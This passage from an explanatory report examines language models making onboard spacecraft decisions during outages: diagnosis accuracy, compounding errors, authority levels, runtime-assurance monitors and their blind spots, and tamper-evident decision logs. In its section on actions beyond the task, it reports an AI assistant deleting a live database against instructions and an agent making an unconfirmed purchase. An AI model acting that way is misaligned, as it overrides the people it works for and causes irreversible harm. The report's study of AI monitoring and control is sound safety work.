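| Large shift in descent: abort | 33% | 83% | 80% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 was the best at diagnosis but made the most dangerous mistake. A vehicle that is nose-down and getting deeper looks normal during a descent, and GPT-5.5 let it continue in two thirds of those trials. The shift in that case was only 1.25 times what the elevator could handle, compared with 2.08 times in level flight, so it was also closer to the limit. Gemma 4 handled every large shift correctly, but only because it aborted every time. A model can therefore diagnose a fault correctly and still choose the wrong action, or choose a safe action without understanding the fault.

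The amount of engineering guidance in the prompt also affected accuracy. The researchers gave the models similar telemetry with three levels of guidance. GPT-5.5 ranked the true cause first in 75% of 40 trials with the most detailed guidance, but in 43% with the least detailed. The true cause was among its top three equally often in both cases. An onboard program that acted only on the first diagnosis would have been much less reliable with less guidance.

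This experiment varied how much the model was told but not how the telemetry was worded. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the effect of wording by rerunning the same tasks with rephrased instructions, reordered data fields or different date formats, then dividing the new accuracy by the original. A model whose accuracy drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.75.

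In an evaluation of 15 models on general tasks, reliability, which includes consistency and calibration, improved far less than accuracy over two years of releases. Engineers can reduce format-related errors on a spacecraft by using one fixed telemetry format and testing it before launch, but the fault itself may change that format. A dead sensor might leave a blank where the model normally gets a number, and a restarted computer might report its readings in a different order.

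### Actions beyond the assigned task

A model can also do something nobody asked for. Rabanser and colleagues cite two incidents from 2025, both in ordinary software on Earth. An AI assistant from the programming company Replit deleted a customer's live database despite instructions not to. Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Two incidents are not enough to estimate how often this happens.

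On a spacecraft, a model told to save power might switch off the radio receiver along with the camera. Both commands are valid and save power, but without a receiver the spacecraft can't receive commands from Earth when the outage ends. A model told to free memory might delete the only copy of a week's observations.

Average scores can hide this danger. Rabanser and colleagues calculate safety as

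S = 1 − P × H

where P is the share of tasks in which the model breaks a constraint and H is the average severity of those violations, from 0 to 1. If a model does something catastrophic in 1% of tasks, H is 1 and S is 0.99, which looks excellent. Over 50 decisions, the same model would have about a 39% chance of at least one catastrophe. The researchers therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate hard constraint. They also use a language model to find the violations, and it could miss some.

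Engineers could withhold the command that turns off the receiver. Withholding commands works for dangers they foresee, but a sequence of permitted commands can still do harm.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose a model decides correctly 98% of the time and makes 50 independent decisions during an outage. The chance that all of them are right is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36, or 36%.

On average, it makes one mistake per outage. The table also includes a longer outage of two weeks. Perseverance's Onboard Planner revises its schedule about 16 times per sol, so a model deciding at that pace would make about 220 decisions in that time.

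| Accuracy per decision | 10 decisions, no error | 50 decisions, no error | 220 decisions, no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 1% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 11% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 80% |

Most errors in such a sequence might be harmless. A mission can survive dozens of badly timed photographs, for example. The calculation is more useful if it counts only errors that endanger the spacecraft, but then engineers need thousands of test cases to establish how often those errors occur.

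Errors in successive decisions aren't independent. The same model makes every decision, often using the same manuals and the same faulty sensor, so whatever caused one error is likely to cause another. A soft error in the model's stored weights can also affect every answer until the software reloads the weights.

The model's notes can tie later decisions even more closely to an earlier mistake. A language model keeps nothing from one run to the next unless software stores it and adds it to the next prompt, so designers give models a log or a memory. In *Toward an Earth-Independent System for EVA Mission Planning*, Li and Whittle describe a memory for a spacewalk assistant. It would hold the mission's goals, the crew's condition, telemetry and earlier exchanges, and supply them for later advice. A mistake stored there can become part of the context for every answer that follows.

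Suppose the small satellite's solar panel B reads zero, as in the earlier example, because its regulator has failed, but the model writes "panel B is dead" in its notes. At the next decision, it has no reason to try the backup regulator. It keeps the camera off, then turns down a heater to save more power. If panel B briefly produces a current, the model dismisses the reading as noise because a dead panel can't produce any. Each step follows reasonably from the note. Similarly, the software on Hakuto-R kept rejecting correct readings from a rangefinder it had already classed as faulty.

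Suppose a model makes 50 decisions during an outage, and each has a 2% chance of introducing a false diagnosis. The chance of no errors is 36%, whether or not a false diagnosis carries over to later decisions. But the average number of bad decisions is 1 if each false diagnosis spoils only one decision, and about 19 if it also spoils all later ones. If the model had a 25% chance of discarding a false diagnosis before each later decision, the average would fall to about 3.5. These percentages are invented, but the example shows why it matters whether a model regularly works out its diagnosis again from raw telemetry instead of its notes.

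The underwater experiment couldn't measure this effect, because each model gave a single response per trial.

### When a crew has nobody else to ask

With astronauts aboard, the crew could make the decisions and use the model only for advice. That reduces the danger if they can recognize bad advice without consulting Earth.

Astronauts do need help in the field. Li and Whittle recall that two Apollo 14 astronauts, walking to the rim of a crater with only a paper map, became disoriented and exhausted and turned back about 40 metres short of it. Li and Whittle consider tracking procedures and monitoring spacesuits highly suitable for automation, but rate troubleshooting and decisions about whether to proceed as only moderately suitable because these depend more on experience. A crew in trouble would probably need the most help with those last two tasks.

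Li and Whittle's system would cite sources and run physical simulations so that astronauts can check its answers. They plan to study how far crews trust the system under realistic communication delays. Until someone studies this, the best evidence on overreliance comes from other fields.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Experience helped, but even the experts often accepted wrong suggestions that they should have rejected based on their own reading of the image.

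An emergency could make this worse. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette and colleagues (2016) filled a building with artificial smoke and set off the fire alarm while a robot pointed the way out. All 26 participants followed the robot, although half had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier.

Neither experiment involved astronauts or a language model. Astronauts train for years on their equipment and can consult each other, which should make them harder to mislead. But a language model can give reasons for its advice, and a well-written reason for a wrong diagnosis might be more persuasive than a bare suggestion or a robot's gesture. Astronauts could write down their own diagnosis before reading the model's, so that they would at least notice a disagreement.

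### When rules and inaction fail

A spacecraft can also be lost without a model on board. Schiaparelli and Hakuto-R were both destroyed because their software followed its rules as written. In 1997, NASA's Lewis satellite began to spin in a flawed safe mode a few days after launch. Its thrusters fired so often to correct the motion that the software disabled them. No operators were on duty overnight. By morning the satellite was spinning with its solar panels edge-on to the Sun and its batteries running down, and operators soon lost contact for good.

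A model might have recognized some of these situations. On Hakuto-R, a general-purpose model with a map of the Moon could have connected the 3-kilometre jump in altitude with the crater rim below. A 300-token answer might take 12 seconds on a commercial accelerator, which would fit into the time available on Hakuto-R. Schiaparelli had time for perhaps one such answer between the first radar reading and the release of the parachute.

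Conventional checks could also have prevented both crashes with far fewer resources, but engineers proposed those checks after the crashes. Almost any accident looks easy to prevent with one more rule once people know what happened. The argument for a model is that it might handle a problem before anyone has written a rule for it.

The underwater tests partly support this. In level flight, GPT-5.5 distinguished the harmless shift from the dangerous one in 58 of 60 trials, without any rule for that fault. A vehicle programmed to abort after every anomaly would have been right in only half of those trials. But GPT-5.5 runs in the cloud, and the smaller models that a vehicle might carry were much worse at telling the two cases apart. Two of them aborted nearly every time, much as a simple programmed rule would.

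Aborting is also a good option for an underwater vehicle, because it can drop its ballast, float to the surface and wait to be collected. A spacecraft with an equally safe fallback benefits less from a model's judgement and is at greater risk if the model is wrong. A lander halfway down has no such fallback, so a model that could assess the situation correctly could be most valuable there, but it would have only seconds to do so.

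## Limits on what a model may decide alone

Spacecraft differ in how safely they can wait for contact to return, so engineers have to specify before an outage which decisions a model may make, under what conditions, and which other software can overrule it.

### Four levels of authority

A model's authority level is how far its output may go without a person's approval.

| Level | What happens without approval | Example |
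|---|---|---|
| Advise | Nothing, until someone reads the output and acts on it | Space Llama answering questions on the ISS |
| Choose from a list | Software carries out the prepared option that the model picks | GPT-4V picking one of three driving modes, in simulation |
| Plan | Software carries out a sequence that the model has put together | Huang and Gao's docking policy, whose waypoints a controller follows, in simulation |
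| Command | The model's commands go directly to the spacecraft's systems | Carrasco and colleagues' agents setting the thrust in Kerbal Space Program |

A model's authority is separate from its capability. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI systems that maintain computer services, ranks the systems by the strongest action they take without a new human decision. A program that gets better at investigating faults but can still only read data gains no authority. By that standard, Claude only advised on the Mars drives of December 2025, because people reviewed its commands before sending them.

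On a spacecraft without a crew, advice has no effect during an outage because nobody can read it, so the practical choice is among the other three levels.

GMV's *Autonomy in Space Systems* lists the European space standards' own four levels of autonomy. At E1, operators control the spacecraft in real time. At E2, it follows a stored schedule, and at E3, it also reacts to events. At E4, it replans its work to meet goals. These levels describe the whole spacecraft, so they don't specify how much a language model aboard may do. For example, Remote Agent, which flew in 1999, fits E4 but had no language model.

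### Conditions on authority

How much authority a model has could depend partly on whether operators can reverse the action. If a model wrongly turns off a camera, the mission loses some pictures until operators turn it back on. But they cannot recover burned propellant or close a cover that opens only once. Engineers could let a model choose freely among reversible actions and either forbid irreversible ones or allow them only when the spacecraft would otherwise probably be lost.

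A problem is urgent if it would cause harm before operators could help. In the earlier power-fault example, turning off the camera was enough to keep the satellite running until the next contact, so the attempt to repair panel B could have waited for operators. If the model were allowed to act alone only on urgent problems, it would lose permission to try the repair once turning off the camera had worked.

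A long outage makes waiting riskier, but it also gives a model more chances to build on its own mistakes. Engineers could therefore widen the model's authority in stages and cap its total actions and propellant use. For instance, only fault protection might act during an expected gap. If contact were a day overdue, the model could choose from a list of tested responses, and after a week it could combine them into a plan. A limit of 20 actions and a small share of the propellant would reduce the damage from a repeated error. These numbers are illustrative, and each mission would need its own.

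When contact returns, the model should return to only advising, and software should cancel any actions still in the queue. A valid command from operators is a better trigger for this than a radio signal alone, because a signal may arrive too garbled to use. Stopping halfway through an engine burn could be worse than finishing it, so every plan needs points where software can safely interrupt it.

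The model's authority should also expire after a set time, even if contact doesn't return. Otherwise, a broken receiver could leave the model in charge indefinitely. When that authority expires, the spacecraft would go back to safe mode and its command-loss sequence, and the model should not be able to change either.

The current operability standard from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization, ECSS (2025), would restrict a model further because it requires recovery from safe mode to take place "under ground control". If a mission followed this literally, a model could act to keep the spacecraft out of safe mode but couldn't bring it out during an outage. The standard also requires fault responses to leave the spacecraft in a deterministic configuration, and to keep it safe even if a recovery action fails. Choosing from a list is the easiest level to reconcile with these rules,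 because engineers know what configuration each response leads to, although they can't be sure which response the model will pick.

The ECSS standard includes a precedent for people granting a spacecraft authority in advance. Some spacecraft have a survival mode, which is more basic than safe mode. The standard lets operators decide beforehand whether the spacecraft may move from survival mode to safe mode by itself.

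### When to act and when to wait

A simple calculation shows how accurate a model has to be before acting makes sense. Suppose a correct action costs nothing, a wrong one costs L, and waiting in safe mode costs C. If the model is right with probability p, acting costs (1 − p)L on average. Acting is better than waiting when

(1 − p)L < C, or p > 1 − C/L.

The table applies the rule to a model that is right 80% of the time, with L set to 100 to represent the loss of the spacecraft.

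| | Waiting is cheap | Waiting is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of waiting, C | 7 | 60 |
| Accuracy needed to act | 93% | 40% |
| Average cost of acting at 80% accuracy | 20 | 20 |
| Better choice | Wait | Act |

A healthy parked rover might be in the first situation, since by doing nothing it would lose some science and run a small risk. A rover with a 60% chance of running out of power before contact returns is in the second. For a lander that will certainly crash if its software does nothing, C equals L and the threshold is zero, so any action with a chance of success is worth trying.

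A correct action usually causes some loss too. If that loss is B, the threshold becomes (L − C)/(L − B). With B at 5, the threshold rises from 93% to about 98% when waiting causes little loss, but only from 40% to about 42% when waiting is dangerous.

The rule fails if p is wrong, and a model's stated confidence is a poor estimate of p. In de Curtò and colleagues' ten scenarios, the models were right 63% of the time, but their average confidence was above 80% whether they were right or wrong. Suppose waiting carries a loss of 25, which puts the threshold at 75%. Software that relied on the stated confidence would act, and its average loss would be 37, more than the loss from waiting.

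Engineers could instead use the model's measured accuracy on similar faults. But if it got 80 of 100 test cases right, its true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 71%, which is below the 75% threshold. An unanticipated fault has no test record, so the model should act on one only if waiting is nearly as bad as a wrong action.

C is also uncertain because it depends on how long the outage will last, which operators know for a solar conjunction but not after an unexplained loss of signal. The model can also wait for only part of the outage. A satellite with three hours of battery left could turn off nonessential equipment, collect half an hour of telemetry, and then decide.

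### Runtime assurance

Engineers can let a model act without trusting it completely if simpler software can stop it in time. Runtime assurance does this with a monitor and a backup controller, both of which engineers verify beforehand:

1. The model proposes an action.
2. The monitor checks whether the flight rules permit it in the spacecraft's current state.
3. The monitor predicts what the action would do to quantities such as battery charge and temperature.
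4. If every predicted value stays within its limits, the monitor passes the action on. Otherwise, the backup takes over with a simple action that keeps the spacecraft safe.
5. While the action runs, the monitor repeats the check with new readings and can still hand control to the backup.

The monitor checks only the action, so engineers don't have to verify how the model chose it. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed this arrangement, called Simplex, in the 1990s, and Sha explained the reasoning in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) notes that the unverified part can be complex software, a neural network or even a human pilot.

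Suppose a small satellite's battery holds 12 watt-hours, and a flight rule forbids draining it below 8. The satellite spends 60 minutes of each orbit in sunlight, when its panels produce 8 watts, and 35 minutes in shadow, when they produce nothing. It uses 4 watts, or 8 with the camera on. The model proposes an hour of imaging.

| Imaging starts | Predicted charge | Monitor's decision |
|---|---|---|
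| At the start of sunlight | Stays at 12 Wh, then falls to 9.7 Wh in shadow with the camera off | Pass |
| At the start of shadow | Falls to 7.3 Wh before sunlight returns | Reject and keep the camera off |

A cruder monitor that used the panels' average output over an orbit, about 5 watts, would have approved both. It would have calculated that an hour of imaging uses a net 3 watt-hours and leaves 9.

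The monitor also has to turn the camera off before the battery falls to its limit of 8 watt-hours. The satellite uses 2.3 watt-hours in shadow even with the camera off, so the backup can't keep the charge above 8 unless it is at least 10.3 when the shadow begins. The monitor therefore has to act in sunlight if the charge is heading below 10.3, with a margin for measurement error. If the true charge at the start were 10% lower than the reading, the imaging in sunlight would leave about 8.5 watt-hours, which is above the limit but too low to enter the shadow.

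### Tests on simulated spacecraft

In *Shielded Deep Reinforcement Learning for Complex Spacecraft Tasking*, Reed, Schaub and Lahijanian (2024) tested a similar battery limit on a simulated satellite. Every three minutes, a small neural network, not a language model, chose between charging, two kinds of imaging, and slowing the reaction wheels, which spin to turn the satellite. It had three orbits to take five pictures of targets on Earth, alternating between the two kinds. The charge had to stay above 20%, and the wheels below 80% of their top speed.

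The monitor, which the researchers call a shield, used a table of 100 possible conditions of the satellite. For each combination of condition and choice, they had run a simulator 10,000 times to see what usually happened next. The shield replaced any choice with more than a 5% risk of breaking a limit. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations of each arrangement.

| Network's training | Shield | Task completed | Limit broken | Satellite failed |
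|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging only | No | 92.7% | 55.3% | 10.9% |
| Imaging only | Yes | 79.2–82.0% | 0.2–0.6% | 0% |
| Imaging and safety limits | No | 90.9% | 11.7% | 1.4% |
| Imaging and safety limits | Yes | 85.2–86.2% | 0.4–0.9% | 0% |

(The ranges cover three versions of the shield, which assess later risks differently.)

The shield prevented every failure but made the satellite complete its task less often. This drop in completion was smaller when the network had learned the limits itself, because the shield then intervened about 4 times in a successful run instead of 14. Reed and colleagues also report that a shield that tolerated no risk never found a safe action. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%, even if the simulator were perfect.

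Training the network with the shield already in place worked worse. The shield then replaced between 46% and 74% of the network's choices on average, and the network completed the task in only 62% to 75% of runs. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, where networks came to depend on the monitor in risky situations unless the training penalized them each time it stepped in. A language model might not develop this dependence, since developers don't usually train one alongside a spacecraft's monitor. Engineers should still put the flight rules in its prompt, test it with the monitor off, and count how many of its proposals the monitor rejects. A sudden rise in rejections during an outage could mean that the model has misunderstood the situation, and software could then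 lower the model's authority.

*Behavioural self-monitoring for autonomous earth observation agents* (2026) proposes something similar for models that interpret satellite images. A separate monitor tracks how reliable each kind of judgement is and can suspend any kind that becomes unreliable. The spacecraft could then use another model or stop any operation that depends on the suspended judgement.

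Hobbs and colleagues built a monitor that enforces 14 constraints at once, covering a satellite's motion, power, temperature and relation to nearby objects. Where possible, it adjusts an unsafe thrust command to make it safe instead of replacing it. This works for steering because a slightly weaker thrust is still useful, but it would rarely work for a language model's choice between two regulators, since there is no option halfway between them.

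Engineers also need evidence that the monitor works. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes monitors that NASA's Langley Research Center flew on drones. The monitors warned of dangerous changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal, before they happened. The developers proved that the monitors' code matched its specification, and used randomized tests to show that the monitors wouldn't crash or use too much memory. Such a proof is possible because a monitor is small, but nobody can do the same for a language model with billions of parameters.

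### What a monitor misses

A monitor catches only the hazards that engineers wrote rules for. The monitor in the battery example would approve an hour of imaging with the camera pointed at the Sun unless it also had a rule against that. *Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that safety filters for spacecraft certify an action based only on an assumed model. If the battery has aged but the monitor's model still describes a new one, its predictions will be too optimistic.

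The monitor usually reads the same sensors as the model, so a bad reading can cause errors in both. On Schiaparelli, a monitor that used the lander's incorrect altitude estimate would have approved releasing the parachute too early. Engineers can improve a monitor by adding checks for impossible values and, where possible, a separate sensor.

The guarantee also depends on the monitor and backup running correctly. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. On a spacecraft with a language model, the monitor and backup should therefore run on the radiation-hardened flight computer, separate from the accelerator that runs the model. However, engineers may not need to verify every backup in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues,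 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace that step, and uses the method to prevent collisions between simulated F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks. But some safe action has to exist, and a lander partway through its descent may not have one.

Even a safe action can be the wrong one. *OrbitTAMP* (2026) tests language models that turn an operator's instructions into a path for approaching another spacecraft. GPT-5.6 Terra did almost as well as the planning software did when given a perfect interpretation of the instructions. Smaller models did fairly well with familiar wording but worse with instructions phrased like radio messages. In some of those cases, the software calculated a path, but not the one the operator had asked for.

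A monitor could check for this if engineers also gave it the mission's aims. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes such a monitor for road vehicles, which rejects a command that would leave the vehicle unsafe or unable to complete its route. A spacecraft's monitor could reject a plan that saves power but leaves too little propellant for the next manoeuvre. It still couldn't check whether the model had diagnosed a fault correctly.

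### Trying actions on a simulated spacecraft

An onboard digital twin could predict problems that a short list of limits doesn't cover. If a model proposed turning towards the Sun to charge the battery, the twin could show that the turn would also overheat an instrument. The twin would have to be much smaller than the one engineers used for Claude's Mars drives, perhaps limited to power, heat, orientation, propellant and data storage.

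Engineers can do much of the simulation before launch. Reed and colleagues' table summarizes about 4 million short simulations, with 10,000 runs for each combination of 100 conditions and four choices. The satellite only has to look up the result. *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024) uses a finer version with 51,450 conditions. A table is fast and easy to check, but it can't cover a fault that its designers left out of the simulator.

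A full twin has a similar problem, because it has to represent the damaged spacecraft. If it still models a failed solar panel as working, plans that drain the battery will pass the simulation. The twin has to be updated with what has failed, and during an outage, the language model might be what updates it. A wrong diagnosis would then lead to both a bad plan and a simulation in which the plan succeeds.

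To reduce this risk, software could simulate the plan under every plausible diagnosis and accept it only if the spacecraft survives in all of them. In the earlier power fault, either panel B or its regulator could have failed. With the camera off, switching to the backup regulator helps if the regulator has failed and does no harm if the panel has, so the software could approve the switch even though the diagnosis is uncertain. Turning the camera back on would be safe only if the repair had worked, so the software would reject that until panel B produced power again.

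Onboard digital twins are still largely an idea. Anderson and Simske recommend twins for testing AI on the ground, and there appears to be no published test in which a twin aboard a spacecraft checked a language model's commands.

### Withholding commands

A more basic protection is to give the model only the commands it needs. These could let it turn off the camera and switch regulators, but not turn off the radio receiver, delete data or change its own permissions. Limits on values also help. For example, a limit could let the model lower a heater's setting by at most 5 degrees.

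Restricting which commands a model can send is not enough if it can also write onboard control procedures. These are small programs that operators load, and ECSS requires that they be able to send any command available from the ground. The model should therefore be able to start only approved procedures, and a separate program should check each request. Some dangerous actions are sometimes necessary, such as disabling the automatic entry into safe mode. Under the standard, this can take two commands, one to unlock the function and one to disable it. Engineers could let only operators send the unlock command.

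Restrictions also prevent some improvised repairs. Ono and colleagues want designers to preserve everything a component can do, including uses that nobody planned. They mention that Deep Space 1 used a science camera to replace its star tracker, the sensor that determines orientation from the stars. They also mention that Japan's Hayabusa probe combined working parts from different ion thrusters. People on Earth worked out those repairs. A model limited to tested responses couldn't have attempted them, yet a general-purpose model might be most useful for this kind of problem. One compromise is to permit unusual combinations only when the spacecraft would probably be lost otherwise.

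### Voting

Software can also ask for several answers and compare them. Suppose each answer is right 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896, or about 90%.

Voting removes random errors like this, but it can't remove an error that all the voters share.

| Cause of the errors | One answer | Majority of three | Majority of very many |
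|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 80% | 90% | Nearly 100% |
| Half shared by every voter | 80% | 87% | 90% |
| All shared | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Requiring all three answers to agree is stricter. If their errors are independent, at least 98% of unanimous answers would be right, enough to pass the 93% threshold for acting when waiting does little harm. The answers would disagree in nearly half of all cases, and the spacecraft would then wait. But if the answers share the same errors, unanimous answers are no more reliable than a single one.

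Majority voting at a low temperature, which De Curtò and colleagues recommend, would achieve little with a single model, because each model in their test nearly always repeated its own answer. Combining several models, which they also suggest, could be less accurate than using the best one alone, because the models they tested differed in accuracy. For example, if three models are right 80%, 60% and 50% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right only 70% of the time.

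The errors probably weren't independent either. Two of the three models made the same mistake about the drifting clocks in the spacecraft swarm, so a majority vote would have made it too. The paper doesn't report how a vote would have done overall. Given how many scenarios each model got right, a vote could have been correct in five to nine of the ten, compared with eight for Llama alone.

Models from different developers may share errors because they were trained on much of the same text. On a spacecraft, they would also receive the same telemetry and manuals, so a misleading sensor reading could lead them all to the same wrong conclusion. A better combination might be a language model and a conventional diagnosis program like Livingstone, which are likely to fail in different ways. The spacecraft would act when their conclusions matched and wait when they didn't, if it could do so safely.

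### Who has the final say

In TechTarget's *GenAI's role in a return trek to the moon and beyond*, Kevin Murphy, NASA's acting chief AI officer, says that in fields with little margin for error, such as space and medicine, "it is humans who have the final say". He adds that AI can't be held responsible for safety. Anderson and Simske say that humans should always be able to override the AI. Their work concerns crewed spacecraft, where a person can do so even when contact with Earth is lost.

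Ono and colleagues want to transfer decision-making authority from operators to the spacecraft. They argue that relying on the ground works worst when something goes wrong, because a spacecraft in trouble often communicates at a much lower rate, as Galileo and Deep Space 1 did. They also compare today's spacecraft with Pioneer 4, a 1959 lunar probe that had no receiver and followed a built-in timer, so it operated without help from Earth but couldn't adapt. Later spacecraft could adapt, mostly by following instructions from Earth, and Ono and colleagues want spacecraft that can adapt without them.

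Decisions can be moved aboard without giving them to a language model. *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (2025) recommends handling each problem at the lowest possible level, for instance with a small program around each control loop. This leaves the higher levels more computing time for harder problems. A language model would then deal only with what the simpler programs couldn't resolve.

Hobbs and colleagues take a position between these two. They define an autonomous system as one that pursues goals "within delegated and bounded authority". In their design, an operator sets the safety limits, chooses which trained network controls the satellite, and can override it with prepared commands. The operator supervises but doesn't approve each action. During an outage, the operator can't override the network, so people can only set limits beforehand and reverse what they can afterwards.

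On that understanding, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Ono and colleagues describe a spacecraft that detects an erupting plume on Neptune's moon Triton and changes course to fly through it. Software checks the manoeuvre against safety and flight rules, which people would presumably have written, before the spacecraft carries it out. Murphy was discussing NASA's use of AI in general and didn't say in those remarks what should happen when nobody can be reached.

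Disagreement remains over who sets the goals. Ono and colleagues want spacecraft to form hypotheses and adapt their own objectives, which goes beyond all four authority levels. They also acknowledge that some missions allow much less practice than others. Operators could review a rover's decisions after each outage and gradually give it more authority, but a spacecraft passing Triton would have to get an irreversible manoeuvre right the first time.

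## Auditing decisions after contact returns

Before operators give a rover more authority, they have to find out what its model decided during the last outage and whether those decisions were sound. They can't tell from the rover's condition alone, because a full battery might mean that the model managed power well or that clear skies made up for a poor choice. Engineers therefore need decision records, each holding the inputs, model version, settings, output and resulting action of one onboard decision. NASA's *Using Software Assurance in AI Systems* (2026) calls this kind of traceability essential for auditing, because it lets engineers reconstruct how a system reached a decision and find anomalies.

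### What a decision record contains

For the small satellite whose solar panel B stopped producing power, a record could look like this:

| Item | Example | Use in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor inputs | Battery at 9 watt-hours, panel B at 0 watts, with times | Check the readings behind the decision |
| Retrieved documents | The flight rule about regulators, with its edition | Find missing or outdated rules |
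| Prompt | All the text the model received, including its own notes | Run the decision again |
| Model and software versions | A checksum for each file | Load exactly the same files on Earth |
| Sampling settings and random seed | Temperature 0, seed 7 | Repeat any random choices |
| Full output | The reasoning and the answer | Examine the diagnosis |
| Rejected alternatives | "Leave the camera on", probability 4% | See how close the choice was |
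| Monitor verdicts | Power budget passed, camera rule passed | Separate the model's errors from the monitor's |
| Command sent | Switch panel B to its backup regulator | Confirm that it matched the answer |
| Measured effect | Panel B at 5 watts ten minutes later | Judge the result |

The random seed is the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices. When a model chooses from a list, software can save the probability the model gave each option. These probabilities are worth saving because the model's own account of what it considered may be incomplete.

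The software should save the inputs before running the model, and save the command before sending it. If the command crashes the computer, the record will end with the likely cause. The software should record the measured effect later, as a separate entry. It should also record decisions to do nothing, since waiting can be a mistake.

A record of which documents a model used helps engineers check its facts, but not necessarily its plan. UC Davis' *AI-Enabled Decision Support for EVA Operations* describes a spacewalk assistant that traces its advice back to procedures and flight rules. The researchers also wrote more than 600 test tasks based on NASA spacewalks. Language models did well at looking up procedures but much worse at planning several steps ahead and handling contingencies.

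### Protected storage and hash chains

The flight computer should write the records, and the model should have no command that changes or deletes them. A hash chain helps engineers check that nothing else has changed them.

A hash is a stricter kind of checksum. Changing one bit of a file gives a completely different hash. With a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. In a hash chain, the software calculates

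hₙ = H(rₙ, hₙ₋₁)

where rₙ is the latest record, hₙ₋₁ is the hash of the previous one and H is the hash function. If a faulty program alters record 20, the hash stored with that record no longer matches. Correcting that hash causes a mismatch at record 21, and so on to the end of the chain.

A program that can rewrite the whole file could change a record and recalculate every later hash. The flight computer therefore has to keep the latest hash and the record count in memory that other programs can't write to. It can also send the latest hash, which is only 32 bytes, to Earth at every contact. Without the count or the latest hash, engineers wouldn't notice if someone had removed the last few records.

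A hash chain reveals changes to the records but can't undo them, so the records also need error correction or a second copy. A bit flipped by radiation causes the same mismatch as deliberate tampering. The chain also can't show whether a record was accurate when it was written, because a false sensor reading still gets a valid hash.

### What to send first

Suppose a model makes 100 decisions a day during a 14-day outage, or 1,400 in total. Each record has 20 kilobytes (kB) of text and 1 MB of images. The text adds up to

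1,400 × 20 kB = 28 MB

and the images to 1.4 GB. A byte has 8 bits, so at 2 megabits per second the text takes 28 × 8 / 2 = 112 seconds, or about 2 minutes. The images take 5,600 seconds, or about 93 minutes. If a relay orbiter is overhead for ten minutes at a time, sending the images will take ten passes.

The first contact after an outage may have a much lower data rate, especially if the spacecraft is in safe mode, so the software could also prepare a 100-byte summary of each decision. The summary would include the time, diagnosis, command, monitor verdict and result.

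| Data | Size | At 2 Mbit/s | At 64 kbit/s | At 4 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 140 kB | 0.6 seconds | 18 seconds | 5 minutes |
| All text | 28 MB | 2 minutes | 58 minutes | 16 hours |
| All images | 1.4 GB | 93 minutes | 49 hours | 32 days |

A ten-minute contact at 4 kilobits per second carries 300 kB. Operators first need to know the spacecraft's current condition and which commands are still in its queue, because these affect what they should send next. If this information takes 20 kB and all the summaries take 140 kB, the remaining 140 kB can hold the full text of seven decisions.

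Those seven should be the ones most likely to affect the next command. They might include the current diagnosis, the decision that first introduced it, any irreversible action, and any command whose measured effect differed from the prediction. The rest of the text can follow, then the images that engineers request.

Engineers should also request a random sample of decisions that the monitor did not flag. If they looked only at flagged decisions, they would never find the errors the monitor missed. The images for 50 decisions take just over three minutes to send at 2 megabits per second. If engineers find no errors in those 50, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%.

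A model might respond differently to a compressed copy of an image than to the original, even if the copy is good enough for people to look at. The spacecraft should therefore keep each image exactly as the model received it until operators confirm that they no longer need it.

### Replaying a decision

In a replay, engineers give the recorded inputs to the same model on Earth, with the same settings and seed. At 12 seconds per answer, one accelerator can replay all 1,400 decisions in less than five hours.

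If the answer differs, a soft error may have changed the result on the spacecraft, but ordinary rounding is another possibility. Computers round after each calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can matter. In 32-bit floating-point format, for example,

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

because the format can't represent 100,000,001. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives the correct result, 1. Different chips split up a model's long sums in different ways, and so can two versions of the same software. The differences are usually tiny, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks. Everything it writes after that token may then differ as well.

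Engineers can avoid much of this by using a spare accelerator identical to the one in space. If a mismatch remains, its pattern offers some clues:

| What engineers find | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| One answer differs, and two options were nearly tied | Rounding |
| One answer differs, although one option was far ahead | A soft error during the calculation, or an incomplete record |
| Several answers in a row differ until the spacecraft reloads the model | A soft error in the stored weights |
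| Answers differ throughout the outage | The wrong model, software or settings on Earth |

If a replay matches the original decision, engineers have reproduced the decision, but it could still be wrong. The models that de Curtò and colleagues tested mostly repeated their wrong answers, so a replay would usually have matched them.

Engineers therefore have to judge the decision separately. As in the proposed station test, specialists can diagnose the fault without seeing the model's answer. They shouldn't know what happened afterwards either, because the outcome can depend on luck as well as on the quality of the decision.

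### Changing one input at a time

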